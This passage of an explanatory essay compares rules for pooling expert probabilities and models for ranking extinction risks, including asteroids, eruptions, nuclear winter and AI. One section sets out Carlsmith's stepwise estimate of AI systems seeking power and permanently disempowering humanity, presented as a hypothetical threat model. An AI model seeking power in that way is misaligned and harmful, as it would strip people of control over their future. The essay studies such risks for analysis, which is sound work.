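| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 0.37% | 0.83% | B |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.16% | 0.87% | B |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with d = 1.5 | 0.006% | 0.08% | B |

A is ten times as likely as B by the mean, but only a tenth as likely by the median. A ranks first by the mean only because of the fifth person's answer. If she had answered less than 3.9%, B would rank first. With the geometric mean of odds, she would have to be 99.98% sure that A would cause extinction for A to rank first.

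Most surveys of existential risk report the median, according to Beard and colleagues. The 2008 survey and the XPT both used it, so B would rank first on their lists.

### What each rule assumes about disagreement

Which rule is right depends on why people disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work this out for pairs of forecasters in *Every pooling rule has its world*. The mean is exactly right if each answer applies to a different case and nobody knows which case is real. In their example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and 80% if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%. A panel on AI would be in the same position if one member had the right theory of how AI will develop and the other answers added nothing useful.

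The geometric mean of odds treats disagreements as multiples, so 0.1% and 10% combine to about 1%. This suits people who have seen the same evidence and misjudge its strength. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, point out that if the true probability is 1%, an answer can be 99 percentage points too high but only one point too low. On a log-odds scale, errors can be equally large in both directions. Tammet and colleagues also find the geometric rule exactly right for two people who have separate evidence and both exaggerate it in a particular way, for instance by stating odds of 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1.

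The median works well if about as many people guess too high as too low, however large their errors are. It can't correct a bias that most of the panel shares. Hanea and colleagues add that ignoring outliers helps only if the outliers are wrong. A trimmed mean also treats the most extreme answers as mistakes, but it averages the rest.

Extremizing assumes that people hold different pieces of evidence. If two people start at 50% and each reaches 80% from independent evidence, someone with both pieces of evidence should be at 94%. But the right correction depends on where they started. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the mean, considers two people who independently arrive at 25%. Their combined evidence justifies 10% if both started at 50%, but 50% if both started at 10%. The usual formula with d = 2 gives 10% in both cases.

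This is a serious problem for rare threats, because people who start from a very low probability and find worrying evidence may still end up far below 50%. Extremizing then lowers their estimate when it should raise it. Hanea and colleagues mention a proposal to move estimates away from the base rate instead of 50%, but note that the base rate is usually unknown. They had to tune their version of extremizing on questions with known outcomes. The setting they used to predict whether social and behavioural science findings would replicate turns an average of 1% into about 1 in 60 billion. They didn't propose that setting for extinction, and nobody has the data to choose a better one.

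If an organiser uses the same d for every threat, extremizing widens the gaps between threats but doesn't change their order. In the example, B goes from about five times as likely as A to 13 times as likely. Using different values of d for different threats can change the order. A would rank first if the organiser extremized only B, with d = 1.4.

### Answers of exactly zero

Suppose the first person changes her answer for B from 0.5% to zero. The mean falls from 1% to 0.9%. The median stays at 1%, and the trimmed mean doesn't change either, because it already left out her answer. But the geometric mean of odds falls to zero, since multiplying anything by zero gives zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* calls this a "veto effect". Tammet and colleagues note that the geometric mean of odds is undefined if one person says 0% and another says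 100%.

Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind, because under Bayes's rule odds of zero stay at zero. Most people who write it probably mean "too small to bother with". Hanea and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to replace zeros with a slightly larger number. The choice of that number can change the order in a ranking of rare threats. If the organiser replaces the zero with 0.01%, the combined estimate for B is 0.40%, still ahead of A's 0.16%. If she replaces it with 1 in a billion, B falls to 0.04% and A ranks first. The order switches at about 1 in a million, and the answers give her no basis for choosing a number above or below that.

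The same calculation applies when someone really does give a tiny number. The geometric rule protects against a single high answer but not against a single extremely low one. One answer below about 1 in a million for B would reverse the order, even if the other four stayed the same.

### Why AI moves the most

When everyone gives the same answer, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all agree. The more people's answers differ, the further apart these rules can get. If the probabilities are small and their logarithms follow a bell curve, then approximately:

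mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the answers. About two-thirds of the answers then lie within a factor of e^σ of the median.

| Two-thirds of answers lie within | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|
| a factor of 1.5 | 1.1 |
| a factor of 3 | 1.8 |
| a factor of 10 | 14 |

If a panel agrees about asteroids to within a factor of 1.5, its mean and median for asteroids will be nearly the same. If its answers on AI typically differ from the median by a factor of ten, the mean for AI will be 14 times the median. Ranking by means instead of medians therefore moves AI up relative to threats that people agree about. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the mean was about three times the median.

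The XPT superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI, but ranking by the mean could reverse that order if the answers for AI were even modestly more spread out. If two-thirds of the answers for nuclear weapons were within a factor of three of the median, AI would have the higher mean as long as it took a factor of more than about five to cover two-thirds of the answers for AI. On extinction, at least, people's answers about AI were spread far more widely than that.

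### The case for the mean

Someone deciding where to spend money usually wants to know the expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that probabilities are therefore the right scale for combining opinions. With eight billion people alive, a 10.2% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 818 million lives, compared with 80 million for a 1% chance. That total depends heavily on whether the fifth person is right, but hardly changes if the first person says 1 in a billion for A instead of 0.001%.

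The essay also defends the mean because it keeps the arithmetic consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The mean gives every event a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, and the total is only about 97%. This matters when an organiser merges or splits categories of threat. Under the mean, the estimates for natural and engineered pathogens add up to the estimate for all pathogens, provided that each person's own answers add up and the two can't both happen. The other rules don't guarantee this. A commenter replied that one can scale the three figures up until they add to 100%. The essay's author answered that the estimate for one event would then depend on whether anybody had asked about the others.

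A mean lets one person set the order, which is the obvious objection to using it. In the example, 800 million of the 818 million expected deaths come from the fifth person's answer. Even if the other four had answered zero for A, any answer from her above 5% would still have put A first. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* notes that an equally weighted mean is vulnerable to malicious or uninformed forecasters. Another comment on the essay gives an example in which nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain.

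A reply to that comment uses the same numbers to make the opposite point. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine look only at the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. Here the outlier's estimate is the only one worth considering, but any formula that uses only the ten numbers gives the same result in both cases.

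The dispute is therefore about how much credence the outlier deserves. An official who accepts 1% for B and trusts the first four people equally about A should still rank A first if she thinks there is more than about a 1.5% chance that the fifth person is right. In the lottery case she can be far more than 98.5% sure that the outlier is wrong, because she can calculate the odds. Few people could honestly be even 98.5% sure that everyone who is very worried about AI is wrong. But the same reasoning would let anybody put asteroids first by writing 50%, so the official needs a reason to take the outlier seriously, such as the outlier's argument or record. The median better describes what a typical panelist believes but is a worse guide to expected losses.

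The geometric mean of odds has a good forecasting record, but mostly on ordinary questions. Hanea and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it beat other simple rules, and commenters on the essay report that the arithmetic mean does worse on Metaculus than either the median or the geometric mean of odds. One commenter also simulated forecasters who each see a different amount of the same unfolding news. Those who have seen more usually give answers closer to 0% or 100%, so a rule that gives extreme answers more influence does better.

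However, that simulation starts from a probability of 50%, which is not the starting point for extinction. In the essay's example, an expert who gives a 10% chance to one exact sequence of 20 coin flips claims to know much more than someone who gives it the standard chance of about 1 in a million. Similarly, someone who says 50% for extinction may be claiming more evidence than someone who says 0.001%. A geometric mean would reduce the influence of the 50% estimate whether it reflects more evidence or a mistake.

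### Weighting experts by test questions

One way to decide which experts to trust is to test them all. In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a method for this, now known as the classical model. As Colson and Cooke explain in *Expert Elicitation* (2018), experts answer the questions that the organisers care about, plus a set of test questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of asking how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200.

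For each quantity, an expert gives a value she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and one she thinks has a 95% chance of being too high. The truth should fall outside her range on about one question in ten. If it falls outside on three in ten, her accuracy score is about 0.07, because a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly or worse 7% of the time. If it falls outside on five, her score is 0.002. She also gets an information score, which is higher when her ranges are narrow. Her weight is the product of the two scores. Accuracy affects it much more, because accuracy scores vary by factors of thousands while information scores vary by a factor of about three. Experts below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst sets the cut-off where the combined estimate scores best on the test questions, then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

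In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, seven of the nine experts received no weight. The weighted combination of their answers scored 0.93 for accuracy on the test questions, compared with 0.04 when all nine experts counted equally. Such uneven performance is common. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies and found that only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 0.05, although all were established in their fields.

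In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights outperformed equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies, but they used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Cooke and colleagues later ran a harder test on 49 studies with 530 experts, using about 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. Performance weights still did better in 42 studies. They gave narrower ranges but were less accurate, with an average accuracy score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The team also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that luck alone could not produce the differences between the real experts.

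The cut-off may be the weak part of the method. In one of the 49 studies, on ice sheets, seven experts' weights varied between none and all of the total, depending on which test questions were used to set them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports simulations in which the version with the best-scoring cut-off gave almost all the weight to one or two of eight experts and did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Without the cut-off, the weighted combination had 13% to 19% less error than equal weights.

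### Why there are few test questions about extinction

Test questions have to resemble the real ones. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because doing well on them doesn't predict accuracy in an expert's own field. For extinction, Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how success at short-term predictions relates to success at long-term ones. In the XPT, forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-term risk estimates.

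The evidence for the classical model also comes from estimates of quantities, such as tonnes of fish, rather than probabilities of single events. Hanea and colleagues explain that scoring event probabilities requires many more test questions because the scores are less stable. The problem is worst for rare events. If an expert correctly gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, there is still about a 5% chance that none of them happens, and she would then look no better than someone who said 0.1%.

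Some fields also have more suitable test questions than others. An organiser could test volcanologists on eruptions, but would struggle to find comparable questions for AI experts. If she weighted the volcanologists by performance and the AI experts equally, the ranking of the two risks could partly reflect the difference in weighting.

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* weights people's answers using their predictions of what others will say, as a substitute for a track record. In the XPT, these weights would probably lower every estimate, because the people who predicted others best also gave lower probabilities. Nobody knows whether the lower estimates would be more accurate.

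### Combining ranks instead of probabilities

An organiser can also ask each person to rank the threats, or derive the ranks from each person's probability estimates, and then combine the ranks, most simply by averaging them. The Borda count gives the same order by adding up points. With m threats on the list, a person's top threat gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and the last gets none.

In the five-person example, the first three people rank B above A, the fourth has them tied, and the fifth ranks A above B. If each tied threat gets a rank of 1.5, B's average rank is 1.3 and A's is 1.7. B comes first, although A has the higher mean probability.

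Average ranks can disagree with medians too. Suppose three people give threat C 1%, 5% and 4%, and give threat D 2%, 6% and 3%, in the same order. The first two people rank D higher, so D has the higher average rank. But C has the higher median, at 4% compared with 3% for D.

Combining ranks helps when people use numbers differently. If one forecaster's probabilities are all ten times another's, both give the same ranking and count equally. A person who can't say whether a risk is 0.001% or 0.0001% may also still be sure it is smaller than another.

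The drawback is that someone who gives two threats 1% and 0.9% has the same influence as someone who gives them 50% and 0.001%. This discards the information that matters most to an official who cares about expected losses.

The Borda count also makes the order of two threats depend on what else is on the list. Suppose three people rank nuclear war first, AI second and climate change third, while two rank AI first, climate change second and nuclear war third. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, AI ranks above nuclear war by seven points to six. If climate change is removed, first place earns one point and second place none, so nuclear war ranks above AI by three points to two, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is worse.

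| | Nuclear war | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three people | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Points from the two people | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

AI wins with 7 points to nuclear war's 6. If the organiser had left climate change off the list, nuclear war would have won by 3 points to 2, even though everybody's opinions were the same. If the rule instead combined the probabilities for each threat separately, adding climate change would affect the order of the other two only if it led people to revise their estimates.

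## Where models supply the probabilities, and what happens when the model is wrong

For some threats, researchers can calculate a probability from inputs such as the dates of past eruptions, instead of asking a panel for one. Other people can check the calculation, so a model is easier to criticise than a panelist's hunch. But researchers still have to choose the inputs and the formula, and two models of the same threat can produce probabilities that differ as much as two experts' estimates.

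### Counting asteroids and eruptions

The simplest model assumes that a disaster is equally likely in every year and takes its average frequency from the past. If it happens once every T years on average, then

chance in the next century = 1 − e^(−100/T)

which is very close to 100 ÷ T when T is large. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, collected published values of T for several natural disasters.

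| Event | Average gap | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of 1,000 cubic km, 2004 estimate | 1.1 million years | 1 in 11,000 |
| Eruption of 1,000 cubic km, 2018 estimate | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Flood basalt (a vast, long-lasting lava flow) | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
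| Dangerously close supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |

The two estimates for eruptions differ by a factor of 65. A huge eruption is less likely than a 1-kilometre asteroid impact under the older estimate, but about 30 times more likely than one under the newer estimate. Beard and colleagues warn that interpretations of the geological record are speculative.

Astronomers can improve on the long-run average for asteroids because they have worked out the paths of 95% of those more than a kilometre wide. ÓhÉigeartaigh, citing Ord, gives the chance that an asteroid of that size hits Earth in the coming century as 1 in 120,000, which is 24 times lower than the long-run average. Nobody can predict the next eruption in this way.

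To turn a frequency into a risk of extinction, the modeller also needs the chance that the event kills everyone. The best evidence for volcanoes is the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past 2 million years. Some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped out humanity, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa did well both before and after it. Most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time either.

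Suppose an eruption of 1,000 cubic kilometres has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, and a 5-kilometre asteroid impact has a 1 in 10 chance. The extinction risk from asteroids is then 1 in 600,000 per century. The risk from eruptions is 1 in 11 million per century with the older frequency estimate, which ranks supervolcanoes below asteroids, and 1 in 170,000 with the newer one, which ranks them above.

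### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

Adding up the known natural hazards leaves out any that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by reasoning from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if natural causes, known and unknown, had together posed a high risk of extinction every year.

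The team assumes a constant extinction rate, μ. The likelihood of a given rate is the chance that a species facing it would survive for t years:

L(μ) = e^(−μt)

At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had roughly a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would have been 1 in 10. The team therefore considers a rate above the first figure almost impossible and a rate above the second unlikely. If the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared count as the record, the 1 in 10 limit falls to 1 in 870,000. (A likelihood measures how well a rate fits the evidence. To get the probability that the rate is correct, one would also need a prior.)

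The table converts these limits to the 78 years between the XPT and 2100.

| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Limit on annual risk | Limit on risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.54% |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.09% |
| 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.009% |

The XPT superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. The 0.54% limit would let natural causes rank above all three. The 0.09% limit puts natural causes below AI, but only the 0.009% limit puts them below nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens too. The limits are upper bounds, not estimates, and the superforecasters' figure for natural causes other than pathogens, 0.0043%, is lower than all of the limits.

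Critics object that nobody could have observed a short survival record. If a species needs a long time to develop science, only species that last that long can study their own fossils, and they will find a long history even if most species like them went extinct early. Researchers call this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow", and Beard and colleagues note that most estimates ignore it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection with four models of how a species becomes capable of science. In one, this happens through a single chance event that is equally likely at any time. The limits then rise by less than a factor of two, however rare the event is, because in a very dangerous world the few species that develop science mostly do so early. If species typically died out within 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to develop, the few that developed it would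 usually have existed for only about 1,000 years.

Two other models, in which the event becomes likelier over time or several steps have to happen, give similar results unless early success is almost impossible. The bound fails if science always takes a fixed time, τ, because the years before τ then carry no information:

L(μ) = e^(−μ(t − τ))

If τ is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years count, and a species facing a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year would have a 70% chance of surviving them.

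The team finds a fixed time implausible because the timing evidently varied a lot. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The team also checked the limits against species whose survival had little effect on whether humans would exist to study them. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and estimated extinction rates for mammals are low enough to fit the 200,000-year limits. This comparison answers the objection well, but it assumes that other species faced similar dangers.

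A bigger limitation is that the bound covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Baum's warning that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that make old hazards more dangerous. For example, air travel could spread a disease that would once have died out locally. The bound still helps in such cases. Someone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, or 870 if the *Homo* limit is right.

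### Nuclear war as a chain of events

No such record exists for nuclear war, so modellers split the risk into steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use only two, the chance of a nuclear war and the chance that it causes extinction. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest upper limit on the risk from all natural causes.

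A fuller chain looks like this, where each factor assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

chance of extinction = chance of war × chance that many cities burn × chance that soot cools the planet × chance that nobody survives the famine

Even the chance of nuclear war is disputed. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a study of leaves as emergency food, cites two models in which the chance of full-scale nuclear war is about 1% a year. That compounds to 63% over a century, compared with Ord's estimate of 5%. If Ord had used 63% and kept his 2% chance that such a war would end human potential, his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war would have been about 1.3% instead of 0.1%. The models also depend on judgement. Martin Hellman estimated the risk of war from a Cuban-style crisis by multiplying estimates for four steps, and Beard and colleagues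 point out that he openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

The next input is the number of weapons. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, proposes scenarios with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's arsenals would allow. Some also assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, but the National Academies committee thinks about half is more likely.

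Soot is the most disputed link. Rain removes it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can block sunlight for years. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, a 2007 study by Alan Robock and colleagues, modelled a war in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs hit cities in the subtropics. It found years of cooling and reduced rainfall, because modern cities contain a lot of fuel and the smoke rises as sunlight heats it.

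In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires that a war of this size between India and Pakistan would start. They report in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* that the fires produced about 3.7 teragrams (million tonnes) of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather could remove it, and no nuclear winter followed. When they instead put 5 teragrams at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, as earlier researchers had, their climate model gave results similar to theirs. The two sides therefore mostly agree about how soot at that height affects the climate. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their dispute to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that follows a bomb.

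The amount of fuel may decide which side is right. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) found no global effect if each square metre of city burns 10 kilograms of fuel. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 such firestorms at once, the soot reaches the stratosphere and cools the surface. The effect lasts about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 also sent smoke high into the stratosphere, which offers some support for the simulated rise. However, they put at most 1/250 as much soot there as the 5 teragrams in the war scenario.

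In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in a strategy that severe cooling would undermine, though he accepts that some of their criticisms are fair. That interest is a reason to check their assumptions carefully, but it isn't evidence about how much fuel a city contains. The National Academies report that researchers know far less about fuel in cities than in wild and rural areas, and they recommend better maps and more testing of fire models. The committee ran no models of its own and mostly avoided choosing between the rival studies. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

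Later studies often start from an assumed amount of soot in the atmosphere. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations with 5 teragrams of soot for a regional war and 150 for a war between the United States and Russia. Its results describe the effects of those amounts, not their likelihood.

The highest famine estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh cites are more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Those simulations assume that international food trade stops, and the larger war involves 4,400 warheads, over twice as many as the National Academies' largest scenario. Even after the larger war, roughly a billion people survive the first two years, and Australia and New Zealand suffer less than most countries. Whether mass famine would lead to extinction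 is therefore still a matter of judgement. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a notice for a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, gives the range of estimated deaths in a nuclear war as "from none to Earth's population".

To see how much the soot dispute could matter to a ranking, suppose there is a 5% chance of a major war by 2100, a 50% chance that it burns many cities and, if the planet then cools severely, a 1% chance that nobody survives. Someone who is 90% sure that the soot will cool the planet gets

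5% × 50% × 90% × 1% = 0.0225%

while someone who gives it only a 5% chance gets 0.00125%. The first figure is above the superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pathogens, and the second is below their 0.0043% for natural causes. Nuclear war would move down two places because of a disagreement about smoke.

### AI risk as a product of steps

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) applies the same method to a threat with no past cases. The report concerns AI systems that can plan, understand how power works in the world, and outperform humans at important tasks. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

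| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but power-seeking ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
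| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Every input is a personal judgement, but the model lets two people who disagree about the total find the step where they differ. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns the report into an interactive calculator and includes estimates from the report's reviewers. The reviewers' median is 9.15%, though some were reluctant to divide the problem as Carlsmith did. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

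One objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps biases the answer downwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, and they forget that if the early steps have happened, the later ones are probably more likely too. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump could fail to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Small errors at each step compound quickly, since ten steps at 95% each multiply to 60%, while ten at 80% multiply to 11%.

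Defenders reply that the multiplication is correct as long as each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. If a disaster needs six things to happen, leaving them out of the calculation doesn't make it more likely. People also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they find a detailed story more believable than a vague one that includes it. Someone who skips the steps and estimates the total directly may overestimate the risk because the story is detailed. Sceptics of AI risk tend to share this worry. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* quotes a typical complaint that the predictions are "a bit abstract and a bit conjunctive", and that such arguments often fail in unexpected ways.

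So a forecaster can't tell from the number of steps alone whether a product is too high or too low. She can test her estimate by dividing the problem differently, say into two steps instead of six, and looking for the source of any large difference. The objection is stronger when it concerns routes to catastrophe that the product leaves out. Carlsmith's product covers only AI systems that take power for themselves, so if his steps are right, the total risk from AI should be at least as high. Ranking his product against a figure for nuclear war from all causes would understate the relative risk from AI.

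Beard and colleagues mention a separate problem with multiplying a panel's median for each step, which is that the result can differ from the median of the members' own products. Suppose three people give the first of two steps 90%, 50% and 10%, and the second 10%, 50% and 90%, in the same order. The median for each step is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. A threat that the panel puts at 15% would therefore rank above this one if we used the median of the products, but below it if we used the product of the medians.

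### Putting distributions on the inputs

Giving each step a single number hides how unsure people are about it. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses causes a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes and spreads, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Modellers can instead give each input a range of values, with a probability for each value. A computer picks a value for every input, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fits such distributions to the reviewers' answers. About a tenth of the results exceed 17%, and about a twentieth exceed 27%.

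To see how this affects the mean and the median, suppose a disaster needs three steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. The mean probability for each step is 50%.

| Steps at 90% | How often | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |

The mean is 12.5%, the same as 50% × 50% × 50%. The median is 4.5%, halfway between the two middle rows. Another threat with a known risk of 6% would rank above this one by the median and below it by the mean. Nearly three-quarters of the mean comes from the case where all three steps are at 90%.

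The mean equals the product of the averages only if the steps' uncertainties are independent. If one unknown fact, such as how hard AI is to control, makes all three probabilities high or all three low, the mean rises to (72.9% + 0.1%) ÷ 2, or 36.5%, even though each step's average probability is unchanged. Bayesian networks can represent such links between inputs, but as of 2020 Beard and colleagues knew of no one who had applied them directly to existential risk.

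Long chains also widen the gap between the mean and the median. As with a panel's estimates, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, and if the inputs are independent, the σ² of their product is the sum of their individual σ² values. One input that is uncertain by a factor of three makes the mean 1.8 times the median, while four such inputs make it 11 times the median. Ranking by means instead of medians therefore raises the estimate from a nuclear model with four such inputs about sixfold relative to the estimate from an asteroid model with one.

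Multiplying the low ends of all the ranges together, and then all the high ends, exaggerates the uncertainty. If each of three independent inputs has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding its high end, the chance that all three do is only 1 in 1,000. Modelers also have to choose the shape of each distribution. The AI model treats the reviewers as a sample, but the spread of opinion among a few reviewers may not match how uncertain anyone should be.

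### The chance that the whole argument is wrong

Distributions cover uncertainty about a model's inputs, but the model itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe. It can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, and those cases can't overlap, so

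P(X) = P(X and sound) + P(X and flawed)

The chance of two things both happening is the chance of the second times the chance of the first given the second. This turns the equation into

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

where the vertical bar means "if". Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

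P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had said one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Risk analysts may be more careful, but their calculations are longer.

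They divide the possible flaws into three kinds, so that

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory didn't include heat from radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

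The paper's main case is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State began running, physicists estimated that the chance of it producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, far more than the risk they had calculated. They had in fact made an error, treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year, so the correction did not reveal a danger.

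*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No argument is reliable enough to justify that number as an overall probability. Ord and colleagues calculated that, with 6.5 billion people alive, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require the probability that the safety argument is flawed and a disaster happens to be under about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They doubted that anyone could defend such a low figure without further argument.

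The formula's weak point is the risk given a flaw, which is the hardest term to estimate and determines the answer in the one-in-a-billion example. A physicist could fairly reply that an unexplained figure of 1 in 1,000 is no better supported than the calculation it replaces. The formula shows that a very small modelled probability depends on a judgement the report left out, but it can't supply that judgement.

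If a model puts a risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be far higher but only slightly lower. This answers a second objection, that a flaw in the model could just as easily mean the risk is lower, although the objection does hold for middling estimates. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and the one in a billion should stand, the overall figure is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

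Model error can change the order of a list of small risks. In this invented example, the physics accident has the lower modelled risk, but the argument behind that estimate is less reliable.

| | Physics accident | Asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the model | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that the model is flawed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk if flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
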